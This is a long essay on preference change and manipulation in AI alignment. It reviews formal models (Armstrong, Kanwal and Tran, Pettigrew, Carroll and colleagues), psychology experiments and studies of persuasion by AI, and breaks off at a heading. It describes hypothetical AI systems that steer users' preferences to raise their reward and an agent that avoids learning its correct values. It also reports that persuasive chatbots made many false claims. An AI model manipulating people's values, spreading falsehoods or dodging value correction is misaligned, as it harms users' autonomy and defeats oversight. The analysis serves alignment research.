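*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preference change in general from permissible change and from outright manipulation. Much of the change it describes happens without a manipulator. People tend to prefer what is easy for them, and they often come to like something because they have already been doing it.

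To judge whether a change is permissible, they look to two kinds of wishes. A meta-preference is about which preferences to have, and what they call a preference-change preference is about how one's preferences form. For example, a smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes. If his wife secretly played him subliminal messages every night, and they worked, he would have the preferences he wished for, but he could still object to how he got them.

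Franklin and colleagues don't define manipulation precisely, but they cite standards from Sunstein, Richard Thaler and Ben Colburn. Sunstein considers an influence manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Thaler uses the term "sludge" for techniques that serve whoever applies them at the expense of the person affected, and the clinics' campaign is an obvious case. Colburn objects to covert influence because it leaves people unable to understand correctly why they have their preferences.

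Letting people set their own terms for which preference changes to accept helps with sudden conversions. Many theories treat calm, well-informed reflection as the right way to form preferences, but Franklin and colleagues point out that favoring such reflection is itself a meta-preference, and that some people may feel their true preferences emerge at emotional moments. If people set their own terms, a man who believes he sees most clearly when deeply moved can accept a change of heart he had at a funeral.

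Colburn's standard is too strict if applied to every preference. Hardly anybody knows why they like the food they grew up with, but that is no reason to disregard their preference. A person's own standards for how preferences should form can also be too lenient. A woman raised through fear in a sect may sincerely believe that this is the right way to raise children. Her indoctrination then meets her standards because it also produced them.

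### Would another influencer have got another answer?

Armstrong proposed a test that doesn't rely on the person's approval. It checks whether a system behaves differently when the same number is added to every score under one possible preference. Suppose an AI system is told to satisfy Ana's preferences but can also change them, and it is scored by whichever preference she ends up with. It could get 6 points if she wanted candour and 9 if she wanted comfort, so it does best by steering her towards comfort. Now add 5 to every score that applies if she wants candour. This doesn't change how Ana would rank her options if she wanted candour, and a system that couldn't influence her would behave as before. But the system that can influence her could now get 11 points from candour and 9 from comfort, so it steers her towards candour instead.

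If such an irrelevant alteration changes what Ana ends up wanting, the system is steering her rather than learning from her. Armstrong generalised the point by saying that in an honest process, the person's final values don't depend sensitively on what the influencer wanted at the start. The campaign against candour fails this test because the same man would have pushed Ana the other way if a rival had hired him. By contrast, visiting a ward where doctors have lied to their patients will affect her in much the same way whoever drove her there.

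Armstrong soon found a way around his own test. A system with almost any aim would benefit from making Ana agree to whatever it suggests. Since many different aims would lead to the same compliant Ana, the result wouldn't depend sensitively on the system's aim, and the worst manipulation could pass the test.

The test also flags innocent influence. If Daniel's friend had loved opera, Daniel might now be at the opera house. Parents who love music or the sea often pass those loves on to their children, who would have cared about other things in other families. And the test doesn't apply to the fox, since no influencer wanted him to stop liking grapes.

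### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran limit how far an AI system may move someone's preferences, whatever the system's aims. This limit is one of five constraints in *Constructive Alignment*, which they call meta-preferences:

- *Inner coherence* limits the conflict, added up over time, among a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values.
- *Reflective endorsement* limits how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course of events, judged by the preferences they have at the end of it.
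- *Bounded influence* limits how far the system moves the person's preferences away from a baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity* forbids any expected increase in factual error among the beliefs that shape the person's preferences.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty* requires the system to keep more of the person's options open when it is less sure what they want.

If the clinics used such a system in place of their campaigner, most of these constraints wouldn't stop it. A thoroughly converted Ana could be free of inner conflict. She would look back with the preferences that the system had given her, so she would endorse what happened. It needn't tell her anything false, and her original preference was too firm for uncertainty to be much of an issue. That leaves bounded influence, which Kanwal and Tran define by comparing what the system does, π, with a baseline, π₀:

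Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]).

Here θₜ is the person's preferences at time t, E is their expected value, and d is a measure of distance. The system may follow π only if Δ(t) never exceeds a maximum δ_max and its sum over the whole period stays within a budget B.

Ana expects that in ten years she will give candour 8.8 points if the clinics leave her alone and 2.64 if they run their campaign. The difference of 6.16 exceeds the limit, δ_max, which is set at 1, so the constraint rules out the campaign.

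It can also catch slow indoctrination. Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula measures the total distance from the baseline at each moment. If the system widens Ana's gap by only 0.2 points a year, the gap still passes 1 in the sixth year.

The formula is weak because it compares only averages. If the campaign has probability q of turning Ana completely against candour, and otherwise has no effect, the gap after ten years is 8.8 × q. A limit of 1 at that point would permit any success rate up to about 11%, so a method that completely reversed the values of one patient in ten could pass. Ana's brother has even less protection, because Armstrong's random robot could make him a fanatic for either side while leaving his expected points at (5, 5), and the formula would measure no influence. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes under π and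 π₀ would fix this weakness.

Even with that repair, the constraint would measure only the size of a change. Suppose a system recommends a film about slaughterhouses to a lifelong meat-eater, who watches it, gives up meat that evening, and is glad of it for the rest of his life. If he wouldn't otherwise have seen the film, he has moved as far from his baseline as someone captured by a cult. Kanwal and Tran are especially concerned about large, rapid shifts that leave people worse off, but the formula has no term for whether people end up better or worse off.

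The verdict also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings, and perhaps a human tutor in education. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. For example, a gambler's urge to gamble might last another ten years if nobody intervened. A system that helped him lose the urge within a month would quickly use up its budget, while one that did nothing would use none of it. A different baseline could permit the system to help him, but anyone who chose it for that reason would already have decided that he is better off without the urge.

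## Weighing the preferences of every period: a formal comparison

The gambler wants to gamble today, but if the treatment works, he will be glad next month that he has stopped. Perhaps his preferences at both times should count, along with those he had before he first saw a casino.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) treats someone making a big decision as if they were deciding for a group made up of their past, present and future selves. Pettigrew had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. He had watched friends become parents and begin to value an evening with their child more than an evening with him, and he didn't know whether to decide by the values he had or by those he might acquire.

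### A weighted sum of selves

To value an outcome, Pettigrew's method asks how much each self who would exist in that outcome values it, multiplies each answer by that self's weight, and adds the results:

U(o) = Σᵢ wᵢ × uᵢ(o).

Here uᵢ(o) is the value that self i gives outcome o, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The person chooses the option with the highest expected U, given what they now believe.

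One of Pettigrew's characters, Aneri, can join the police or become a conservation officer. Police work would frustrate her now because it leaves little room for self-direction. But people tend to absorb the values of their workplace, and after training she would probably fit the police very slightly better than she now fits conservation. Suppose conservation is worth 7 to her both now and later, while police work is worth 3 to her now and would be worth 7.5 once she became an officer. If her present and later preferences get equal weight, conservation scores 7 and police work scores 5.25. Police work scores higher only if her present preferences get less than a ninth of the total weight. If only her later preferences counted, she would choose the police because it scores half a point more.

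The sum can also give an answer where deference fails because the later self would disapprove of either choice. Suppose Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Suppose also that the finished novel is worth 8 to her now and 3 to the stricter reader she would become, while not writing it is worth 4 to her both now and later. With a weight of one half on each period, the sum is 5.5 for writing the novel and 4 for not writing it.

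### Who sets the weights?

The chooser sets the weights, within limits. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* argues that these limits come from something like a moral duty to one's other selves. Future selves must get some weight because the decision affects them. Past selves may have a claim too, if their sacrifices put the chooser where she is.

Blandine dreamed for years of being a musician, recently lost all interest, and now has offers from a band and a university physics department. Few people would tell her to join the band because of a dream she no longer has. But suppose her younger self gave up a year of concerts to pass the exams that got her into university. Her younger self would then have some claim on her, though spending forty years in a band would be a strange way to honor it.

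The weights may also change as the person ages. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that people who reassess their weights at every decision can end up with inconsistent plans. Fernando, another of Pettigrew's characters, can make a binding pledge to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He likes the idea now but knows that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Suppose he now rates the pledge at 8 and his children's inheritance at 4, and will rate them at 3 and 9 when he retires. If whichever self is choosing gets a weight of 0.7 and the other gets 0.3, the pledge scores 6.5 today against 5.5 for the inheritance, but only 4.5 against 7.5 in retirement.

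Fernando could avoid the reversal by giving the two periods fixed weights. Equal weights, for example, favour his children by 6.5 to 5.5 whenever he calculates. But someone has to choose those weights, and it isn't obvious why Fernando at forty should choose them for Fernando at seventy. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that people can separate their weights from their values. For example, a man who despises conspiracy theories already has a view on how much to count the preferences of the happy conspiracy theorist he might become.

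### A self made to order

Suppose the police academy could make its graduates love the job so much that police work would be worth 20 to the officer Aneri would become. With equal weights, joining the police now scores higher, 11.5 to 7. Staying out would score higher only if she gave her present self more than about three-quarters of the weight.

A limit on intensity would help. If no self could give an outcome more than 10, the police would score 6.5 and she would choose conservation. Pettigrew discusses several ways to put different selves' preferences on a common scale, including a zero-one rule, which sets every self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1.

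Without a common scale of this kind, the option with the highest sum can even be one that every self opposes. Suppose the training makes Aneri more enthusiastic about everything, so that the officer would rate police work at 12 and conservation at 13. Both selves then prefer conservation. But with equal weights, police work scores 7.5 and conservation scores 7, because the enthusiastic officer's ratings count only if Aneri joins the police and that officer comes to exist.

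Pettigrew later looked for a way to test nudges that cause people to approve of them. As Carroll and colleagues summarise his proposal, people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it, using their weighted sums rather than only their values at the time. This is stricter than requiring later approval alone, but it may not stop the academy, since Aneri's sum before training already includes the adoring officer's 20 points. To protect herself, she would have to give such a self little weight, and she would need a reason to treat it differently from a self she might grow into on her own.

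### When someone else does the choosing

Aneri is choosing for herself, whereas Carroll and colleagues consider an AI system that acts on a person's behalf and can change what that person wants. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores what happened. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward over a number of steps called the horizon, H.

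The standard model uses a single fixed reward function. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, lets it change. It has five parts, M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions the system can take.
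- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in world state s and cognitive state θ, leads to s′ and θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person would give a step if they judged it from cognitive state θ.

The person needn't be in state θ when the step happens. For example, the model can represent a sober person's view about what a friend should do for them when they are drunk. In the model, a situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

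One could try to remove the ambiguity by treating the person's cognitive state as a fact about the world and using a single reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues reply that this either means judging each step by the preferences the person has at that step, which is only one of several options, or leaves open whose judgement to use.

In their definition, a policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the person's future cognitive states from what they would be under π_noop, a policy of doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person. The definition includes side effects, so a system can have such an incentive without aiming to change anyone.

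### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him some, which puts him in an "influenced" state in which he wants more of them, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. He scores the system's actions as follows:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
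| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

In discussing Bob, Carroll and colleagues give the scores for showing him the theories. The scores for doing nothing come from another of their examples, which they describe as mathematically identical to Bob's.

Suppose the system tries to maximise Bob's satisfaction as he experiences it, which is the sum of R_θₜ, where θₜ is his cognitive state at step t. If it always does nothing, his total over H steps is 10H. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, he loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. Doing nothing gives the higher total over one step (10 against −100) and over two (20 against 0). Showing him conspiracy theories gives the higher total over three steps (100 against 30), and the gap grows with each further step.

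Natural Bob could give the prospect a lower score to reflect how much he hates it, but this wouldn't settle the matter, because influenced Bob could raise his own score in response, and there is no natural point at which the two would stop. A lower fixed score would only delay the result. If the first exposure lost Bob a million points, influencing him would still give the higher total after about 11,000 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two cognitive states and no way to return to the first. If the average reward after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, a long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile.

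If we use Bob's final preferences to judge every step, the system should influence him even when there is only one step. Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist and then scores what happened at 100. Had the system done nothing, natural Bob would have scored the outcome at 10. The calculation leaves out the penalty of 100 that natural Bob would have given to being influenced, because his preferences have been replaced.

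Judging by his initial preferences protects natural Bob. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he wants, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he returns to his natural state, it will ignore his objections and convert him again. Asking him about his preferences from time to time may not help, because influenced Bob will keep saying he wants to stay as he is.

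### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the three already applied to Bob:

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at that step | Influence him if there are at least three steps | Favours making him easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Influence him from the first step | Ignores any objection he has lost by the end |
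| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | Do nothing if he starts natural; influence him if he starts influenced | Locks in his starting preferences and can leave him miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would probably have at that step if the system did nothing | Do nothing | Gives up on improving his preferences beyond their natural course, and can still cause bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at that step, using only policies that leave his natural development unchanged | Do nothing | Can leave the system almost nothing to do |
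| Myopic reward | Those he has at that step, without looking ahead | Do nothing while he is natural; influence him while he is influenced | Allows influence that pays off immediately |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose, and the result can still move him away from the chosen set |
| Pareto-unambiguous desirability | All those he could come to have | Do nothing | Often permits only inaction |

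The privileged set could belong to an idealised self, as in coherent extrapolated volition. Some existing systems resemble other rows. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over time is close to real-time reward, because people click according to what they want at that moment. Carroll and colleagues also compare final reward to how companies train chatbots on people's ratings of answers they have just read. By the time people rate an answer, it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

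A system that ignores changes in someone's preferences can still have an incentive to cause them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though an AI assistant could motivate him to start. Once he is writing, he dislikes it and scores each step at −10. If the assistant judges every step by his initial ambition, it will keep him writing indefinitely. Using the preferences he would have had without the assistant gives the same result, because he would have stayed ambitious.

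Under final reward, the best policy is stranger. It keeps Derek writing poetry until the last step and then has him stop, presumably because he then becomes ambitious again and can look back with satisfaction on all the poetry he wrote.

Whether the assistant wrongs Derek is debatable. He said he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and someone who values achievement over contentment may side with him. Carroll and colleagues count his case as a failure, but they say their verdicts are value judgements that readers may disagree with.

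Changing how far ahead the system looks doesn't remove the problem either. A myopic system leaves natural Bob alone because he would immediately lose 100 if it influenced him. But clickbait gets more clicks today while making readers disillusioned with what they see tomorrow, so a myopic system will serve it and a more far-sighted one won't. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to find slower strategies, such as addicting its users.

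### Choosing what to learn

Bob's system already knows what each possible Bob wants. A system that is still learning what to value can also influence which values it learns by choosing what to find out. Armstrong illustrates this with an agent that assigns equal probability to baking cakes being good and to killing people being good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is good before it acts.

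Suppose the agent uses its present values to judge what it will do later. If it asks, there is a 50% chance that it will hear "cake" and bake one cake, worth 0.5 by its present values, and a 50% chance that it will hear "death" and cause three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. Like a system that follows Bob's initial preferences, it resists a change in its values because it judges the future by the values it has now.

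The agent can correct this by judging each possible future by the values it would then have reason to hold. Asking is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks. But if it works out in advance that the answer will be "cake", asking would lead to one cake, worth 1, while staying uncertain would still let it count three deaths as worth 1.5. It again prefers not to ask. If cakes were the easier option, it would be eager to ask and would even give something up to get the answer.

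People, too, sometimes avoid information that they expect to change their preferences. A meat-eater may refuse to watch a film about slaughterhouses because he expects it to put him off eating meat. Armstrong introduced conservation of expected ethics to prevent this kind of avoidance.

Armstrong also proposes an "indifferent" agent. It pursues one set of values until its values change and another set afterwards, and it gains nothing by encouraging or blocking the change. This removes its motive for manipulating what it learns, but only for the kinds of change its designers have programmed it to accept, so they still have to decide which kinds to include.

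### Satisfying preferences or creating them

Real-time reward gives the wrong result for Bob because it counts satisfying a preference the system has just created as a gain. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined someone offering to inject you with an addictive drug. You would wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The desire would be painless as long as you got the dose promptly, and you would have a lifetime's supply. Satisfying so many strong desires hardly seems to make your life better.

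Christoph Fehige argued in 1998 that people have reason to satisfy the preferences that exist but no reason to create satisfied ones. On his view, a satisfied preference is no better than no preference, and only frustrated preferences count against an outcome. One way to apply this to Bob is to measure how far each step falls short of the best score available to him in his state at that step. The shortfall is 110 at the first step and zero afterwards if the system always influences him, and zero at every step if it does nothing. Doing nothing therefore ranks higher at every horizon, however satisfied Bob is after being influenced.

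But this gives the wrong result if Bob starts out influenced. Stopping the conspiracy theories would then leave him 200 short for one step, while continuing them would leave no shortfall, so on this view the system should continue. The view also seems to favour removing any want that is hard to satisfy. If Ruth took a pill that stopped her from wanting anything, none of her preferences would ever be frustrated again.

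Another version is a preference-affecting view, modelled on the person-affecting views in population ethics, on which adding a happy person is not in itself an improvement. Satisfying a preference counts as a benefit only if the person already has it or will have it whatever anyone chooses. Frustrating a preference that exists only because of the choice may still be a harm. Ruth's pill no longer looks attractive, because it would defeat things she already wants for her future. The view also explains why the love Harman's fourteen-year-old would feel for a child is no reason for her to conceive one, and why the police academy can't persuade Aneri by promising to make her adore the job.

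But it makes ordinary growth hard to value. Daniel's new love of jazz counts only because he had already suspected that he was missing something. Parents who teach a child to read can appeal to many things the child will want anyway, such as earning a living. They would find it harder to defend violin lessons this way if the child would otherwise never have cared about music. Someone who thinks that a child's life goes better with a love of music has to say that some preferences are worth having, and can't appeal only to the value of satisfying preferences.

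### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues also try a rule that avoids ranking the selves. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every reachable cognitive state judges it to be at least as good as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of the policy, judged throughout from cognitive state θ. The system then rules out any passing policy if another passing policy is better for one self and no worse for the others. The rule needs no common scale for different selves, because each self compares policies only by its own scores. It also extends Pettigrew's before-and-after test from single nudges to long sequences of actions.

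The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI system can persuade Taylor to do either, and Taylor would then prefer that career to the other. But Taylor considers remaining stuck the worst option now, and would still think so as a cook or a teacher. The system may therefore encourage either career, and the rule lets it choose which.

Bob's two selves have no such common ground. Natural Bob scores each time the system shows him a conspiracy theory 110 lower than doing nothing. He therefore vetoes any policy that might show him one, which leaves only inaction.

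If pressure could produce any preference, the same thing would happen to everyone. Suppose a person could reach a cognitive state in which they want the system to leave them alone, and so score inaction at 0 and every other action at −1. Inaction then gives them a total of 0, while any policy with some chance of acting gives them a negative total and fails. Inaction always passes, because it is at least as good as itself. One such reachable preference would block every policy except inaction, even if all the person's other possible selves would welcome the help. Kanwal and Tran conclude that this kind of caution makes alignment trivial unless people have some way to evaluate changes of preference.

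A preference counts as reachable if at least one policy has any chance of producing it. Taylor could therefore lose the system's help with choosing a career because the system could, through elaborate manipulation, turn Taylor into someone who values indecision. The rule gives that possible self a veto even though the system would never attempt the manipulation. A more powerful system can reach more such selves, so the rule allows it to do less.

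Giving a veto only to selves that would arise by legitimate means would restore Taylor's career advice, but it would require a standard of legitimacy, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Giving an idealised self a say as well wouldn't help, because it would only add another possible veto.

The rule also depends on what counts as doing nothing. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers who measure the influence of social media have used a chronological feed, random recommendations, and no platform at all as baselines. Whether a policy passes could depend on which of these is used.

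### Bob and Diana

Bob's missing scores come from an example about Diana, who is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or take no action. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and inaction at 10. Once a nudge has energised her, she scores further nudges at 100 and inaction at −100, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired.

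Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, and the actions change her cognitive state in the same way as his. Yet many people who would never let a system turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist would be happy for Diana to get her nudge. A rule based only on the scores and the changes in cognitive state can't give both answers, so if it protects Bob, it must also rule out Diana's nudge.

One reply is that the model leaves out relevant facts. Perhaps Diana hired the trainer for evenings like this, whereas Bob never asked anyone to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could separate the two cases, but they think it would be very hard in practice to include everything relevant. Someone would also have to recognise, without help from the scores, that hiring the trainer was relevant.

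They suggest extending the model to let people score changes from one cognitive state to another, which might help. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued it slightly less, and he expects that spending time with his friend Gail would have that effect. In the extended model, he could give a high score to becoming a little more like her. Diana could also say that she welcomes the change from tired to energised, but she might say so only when she is energised.

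Carroll and colleagues aren't sure that the trainer should nudge Diana, because she may be right to want to be left alone. If she has been up all night with a sick child, tired Diana is probably the better judge of whether she should go for a run.

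## How far pressure changes preferences: the evidence

Diana needs only a nudge to go from wanting to stay on the couch to wanting to work out. Armstrong makes the much stronger claim that people will endorse or reject almost anything in the right situation. Psychologists have long tried to change what people say they want, and AI researchers have recently started trying too.

An experiment can change a person's answer without changing her values. Suppose a voter who supported a higher petrol tax now says she opposes it. She may have misread the question or wanted to please the interviewer. She may have come to believe that the tax wouldn't reduce pollution, while caring about pollution as much as before. Or she may care less about pollution than she used to. Her values have changed only in the last case, but most experiments record only the answer, so they can't show which of these happened.

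### Defending a choice one didn't make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues published the first choice blindness experiment in 2005. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes how they showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. They then showed people the chosen face again and asked them to explain their choice, but on some trials they secretly showed the rejected face instead. People often failed to notice the swap and readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected.

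Few people have firm views about strangers' faces, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the same trick on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They secretly reversed two of each participant's answers on a survey covering general principles and current controversies. They found that 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had answered moments earlier.

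Hall, Strandberg and colleagues tested voters in the final weeks of Sweden's 2010 election campaign (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). Each person marked a voting intention on a 100-millimetre line from certain left to certain right, and rated 12 statements on issues such as petrol tax and nuclear power. For 113 of the 160 people analysed, the experimenter secretly filled in a second sheet that favoured the other side, stuck it over the original, and asked the person to explain the answers.

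People corrected only 22% of the altered answers they discussed. When the experimenter added up the answers, 92% accepted a total that placed them in the opposite camp. When they then marked their voting intention again, it had moved an average of 16 millimetres towards the false total, compared with less than 2 millimetres in the control group.

Hall and colleagues concluded that 48% of the voters were open to changing sides, although polls at the time found only about 10% undecided. The 48% includes people who were undecided before the experiment. Only 29% gave up a side they had stated, with 10% switching to the other coalition and 19% becoming undecided. About half of those who didn't move said their political identity or voting history mattered more to them than the total.

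Nobody knows how long these changes would have lasted, because the experimenters revealed the trick straight away. The result also may not hold everywhere. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, used a similar method in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. They also found that people felt less confident about altered answers than about their own, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, which suggests that something of the original opinion survived. *Depolarizing American voters* concludes from similar experiments in the United States that false feedback can make people see themselves as more open to competing candidates "at least momentarily".

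### A week later

In the first experiment of *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), 140 people recruited on a Swedish university campus rated policy statements on a tablet, which then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only had to confirm the answers they saw, while the rest also had to explain them. Everyone rated the same statements again a few minutes later and once more after about a week, and only then learned that the tablet had changed their answers.

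People accepted about half of the altered answers. After they accepted one, their next rating was on the altered side of the midpoint 73% of the time, and a week later it was still there 41% of the time. These figures overstate the effect of altering the answers. People mostly corrected the answers they felt sure of, so the accepted ones were disproportionately weak opinions. In addition, 12% of the unaltered answers had crossed the midpoint by the end of the week.

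A fairer comparison is between all the altered answers, including those people corrected, and all the unaltered ones, because the tablet altered answers at random. On a 100-point scale, the alteration weakened people's original opinions by about 13 points after a few minutes and by 4 to 5 points after a week. The effect is real and surprising, given that nobody had offered an argument, but a 5-point shift would turn few firm supporters of a policy into opponents.

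Among people who accepted an altered answer, those who had to give reasons for it initially moved nearly 10 points further than those who only confirmed it. A second experiment with 232 people replicated the main findings. Participants who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking corrected more of the alterations, but those who were more involved in politics did not.

Strandberg and colleagues describe the trick as giving people false beliefs about their own earlier attitudes. Someone who thinks she supported a policy an hour ago looks for reasons to support it and finds some that persuade her. The experiments show that a person's ability to give sincere reasons for a preference is poor evidence that she held it before somebody interfered. A later self could therefore fluently defend a preference that somebody had planted. The experiments can't show whether participants came to care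 about different things or only changed their answer to one question.

### Forecasting one's own change

People also change over the years without anyone tricking them, and they seem to underestimate how much they will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson gave the best-known evidence in *The End of History Illusion* (2013), a study of more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the previous ten years, and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. This let them compare the forecasts of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, which cover the same decade of life.

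At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The pattern also appeared in what people said they would spend. They would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see a concert now by the band they liked best ten years ago.

This is a problem for anyone who bases a decision on expected future preferences. Ana forecast an 80% chance that she would value candour as highly in ten years as she does today. If she has underestimated how much people change and the true chance is 60%, candour's expected score falls from 8.8 points to 7.6. That error would exist even if no campaigner tried to change her values.

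The comparison depends on memory, and people may exaggerate how different they used to be. Quoidbach and his colleagues partly met this objection with data from a separate study that had measured the same adults' personalities twice, about ten years apart. The measured changes agreed better with people's memories than with their forecasts. The researchers had no such check for values. A decade of change also includes the effects of learning, aging and other people's influence, so it doesn't show how much of the change someone could have directed.

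### Prisoners who complied and went home

The Chinese officers who held American prisoners during the Korean War tried to direct how the men's preferences changed, and they had much more control than any experimenter has. They decided what the men ate, which letters reached them and whom they lived with, in some cases for more than two years. They separated the men from their leaders and made them attend lectures and discussion groups. They began with small requests, such as an essay admitting that the United States had faults, and moved on to petitions and broadcasts.

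The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed prisoners of war on their way home from Korea and reported in 1956 that the Chinese indoctrination programme had produced a good deal of collaboration but very few converts. An army study classed about 15% of returning soldiers as serious collaborators and about 5% as active resisters. The other 80% had mostly tried to get by. About 4,400 Americans came home and 21, or about one in 200, refused to, though most of those 21 eventually returned.

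The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton reached a similar conclusion about a harsher programme. He interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through what the Chinese authorities called thought reform. Some of the Westerners came to believe in prison that they were guilty of crimes they hadn't committed. Few kept their captors' outlook for long after release.

A soldier who signed a petition in return for cigarettes may have changed his behaviour without changing his values. If someone had asked him in the camp what he wanted for his country, he would have said what was safe to say there. So the prisoners are good evidence that pressure can make people claim new values, but poor evidence that they come to hold them.

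These figures also have weaknesses. There was no comparison group, and men who went home with communist sympathies had good reason to hide them, since the army prosecuted some collaborators. Some of the 21 may have stayed behind because they feared punishment rather than out of conviction. The captors were also trying to persuade hungry men who regarded them as enemies, which are poor conditions for changing minds.

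The low number of converts may also understate how far pressure can change preferences, because the prisoners went back to families, newspapers and neighbours that supported their old views. Someone who acquires new values from a spouse, an employer or a whole society may never leave, in which case nobody learns whether those values would have survived a move. Ruth's ten years among ambitious surgeons could affect her more than a prison camp would, because she might like the surgeons and stay.

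### Arguing with an AI system

The campaigner in Ana's story relied on repetition and agreeable company. A chatbot can easily provide both, and researchers have measured how much it can change people's opinions in one conversation.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues, balanced between left and right. Persuasive conversations moved agreement by an average of 9.4 points out of 100, relative to people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated from their data that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5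 if they had disagreed at the start.

The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. Telling the model to fit its argument to the person's moral outlook (moral reframing) worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Giving it personal information about the participant never added more than a point. This suggests that the conversations mainly changed people's beliefs about the issues and left their values largely unchanged, though the researchers didn't measure values separately.

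In the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of these were inaccurate. A participant would have heard six or seven falsehoods in a few minutes. If she then changed her mind, she might seem to have learned something, and so to resemble the better-informed friend whose advice Arntzenius would take. Her new opinion might fully fit her own values, given what she now believed, and still be one she would drop after checking the facts.

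Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled people. Across four experiments they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine. In three of the experiments the subject was one of ten British policy proposals, and a typical conversation took 14 minutes. The researchers measured each effect against a chat about something unrelated to politics:

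| Persuader | Immediate effect, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them. The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. It then made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

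Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders. In Ana's case, the campaigner needed a success rate of about 43% to reverse her instructions. The 48% and 43% figures are close but not directly comparable, because the campaigner had to turn Ana's complete commitment to candour into complete commitment to comfort, whereas a participant whose support rose from 40 to 55 would count among the 48%.

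### Ten months later

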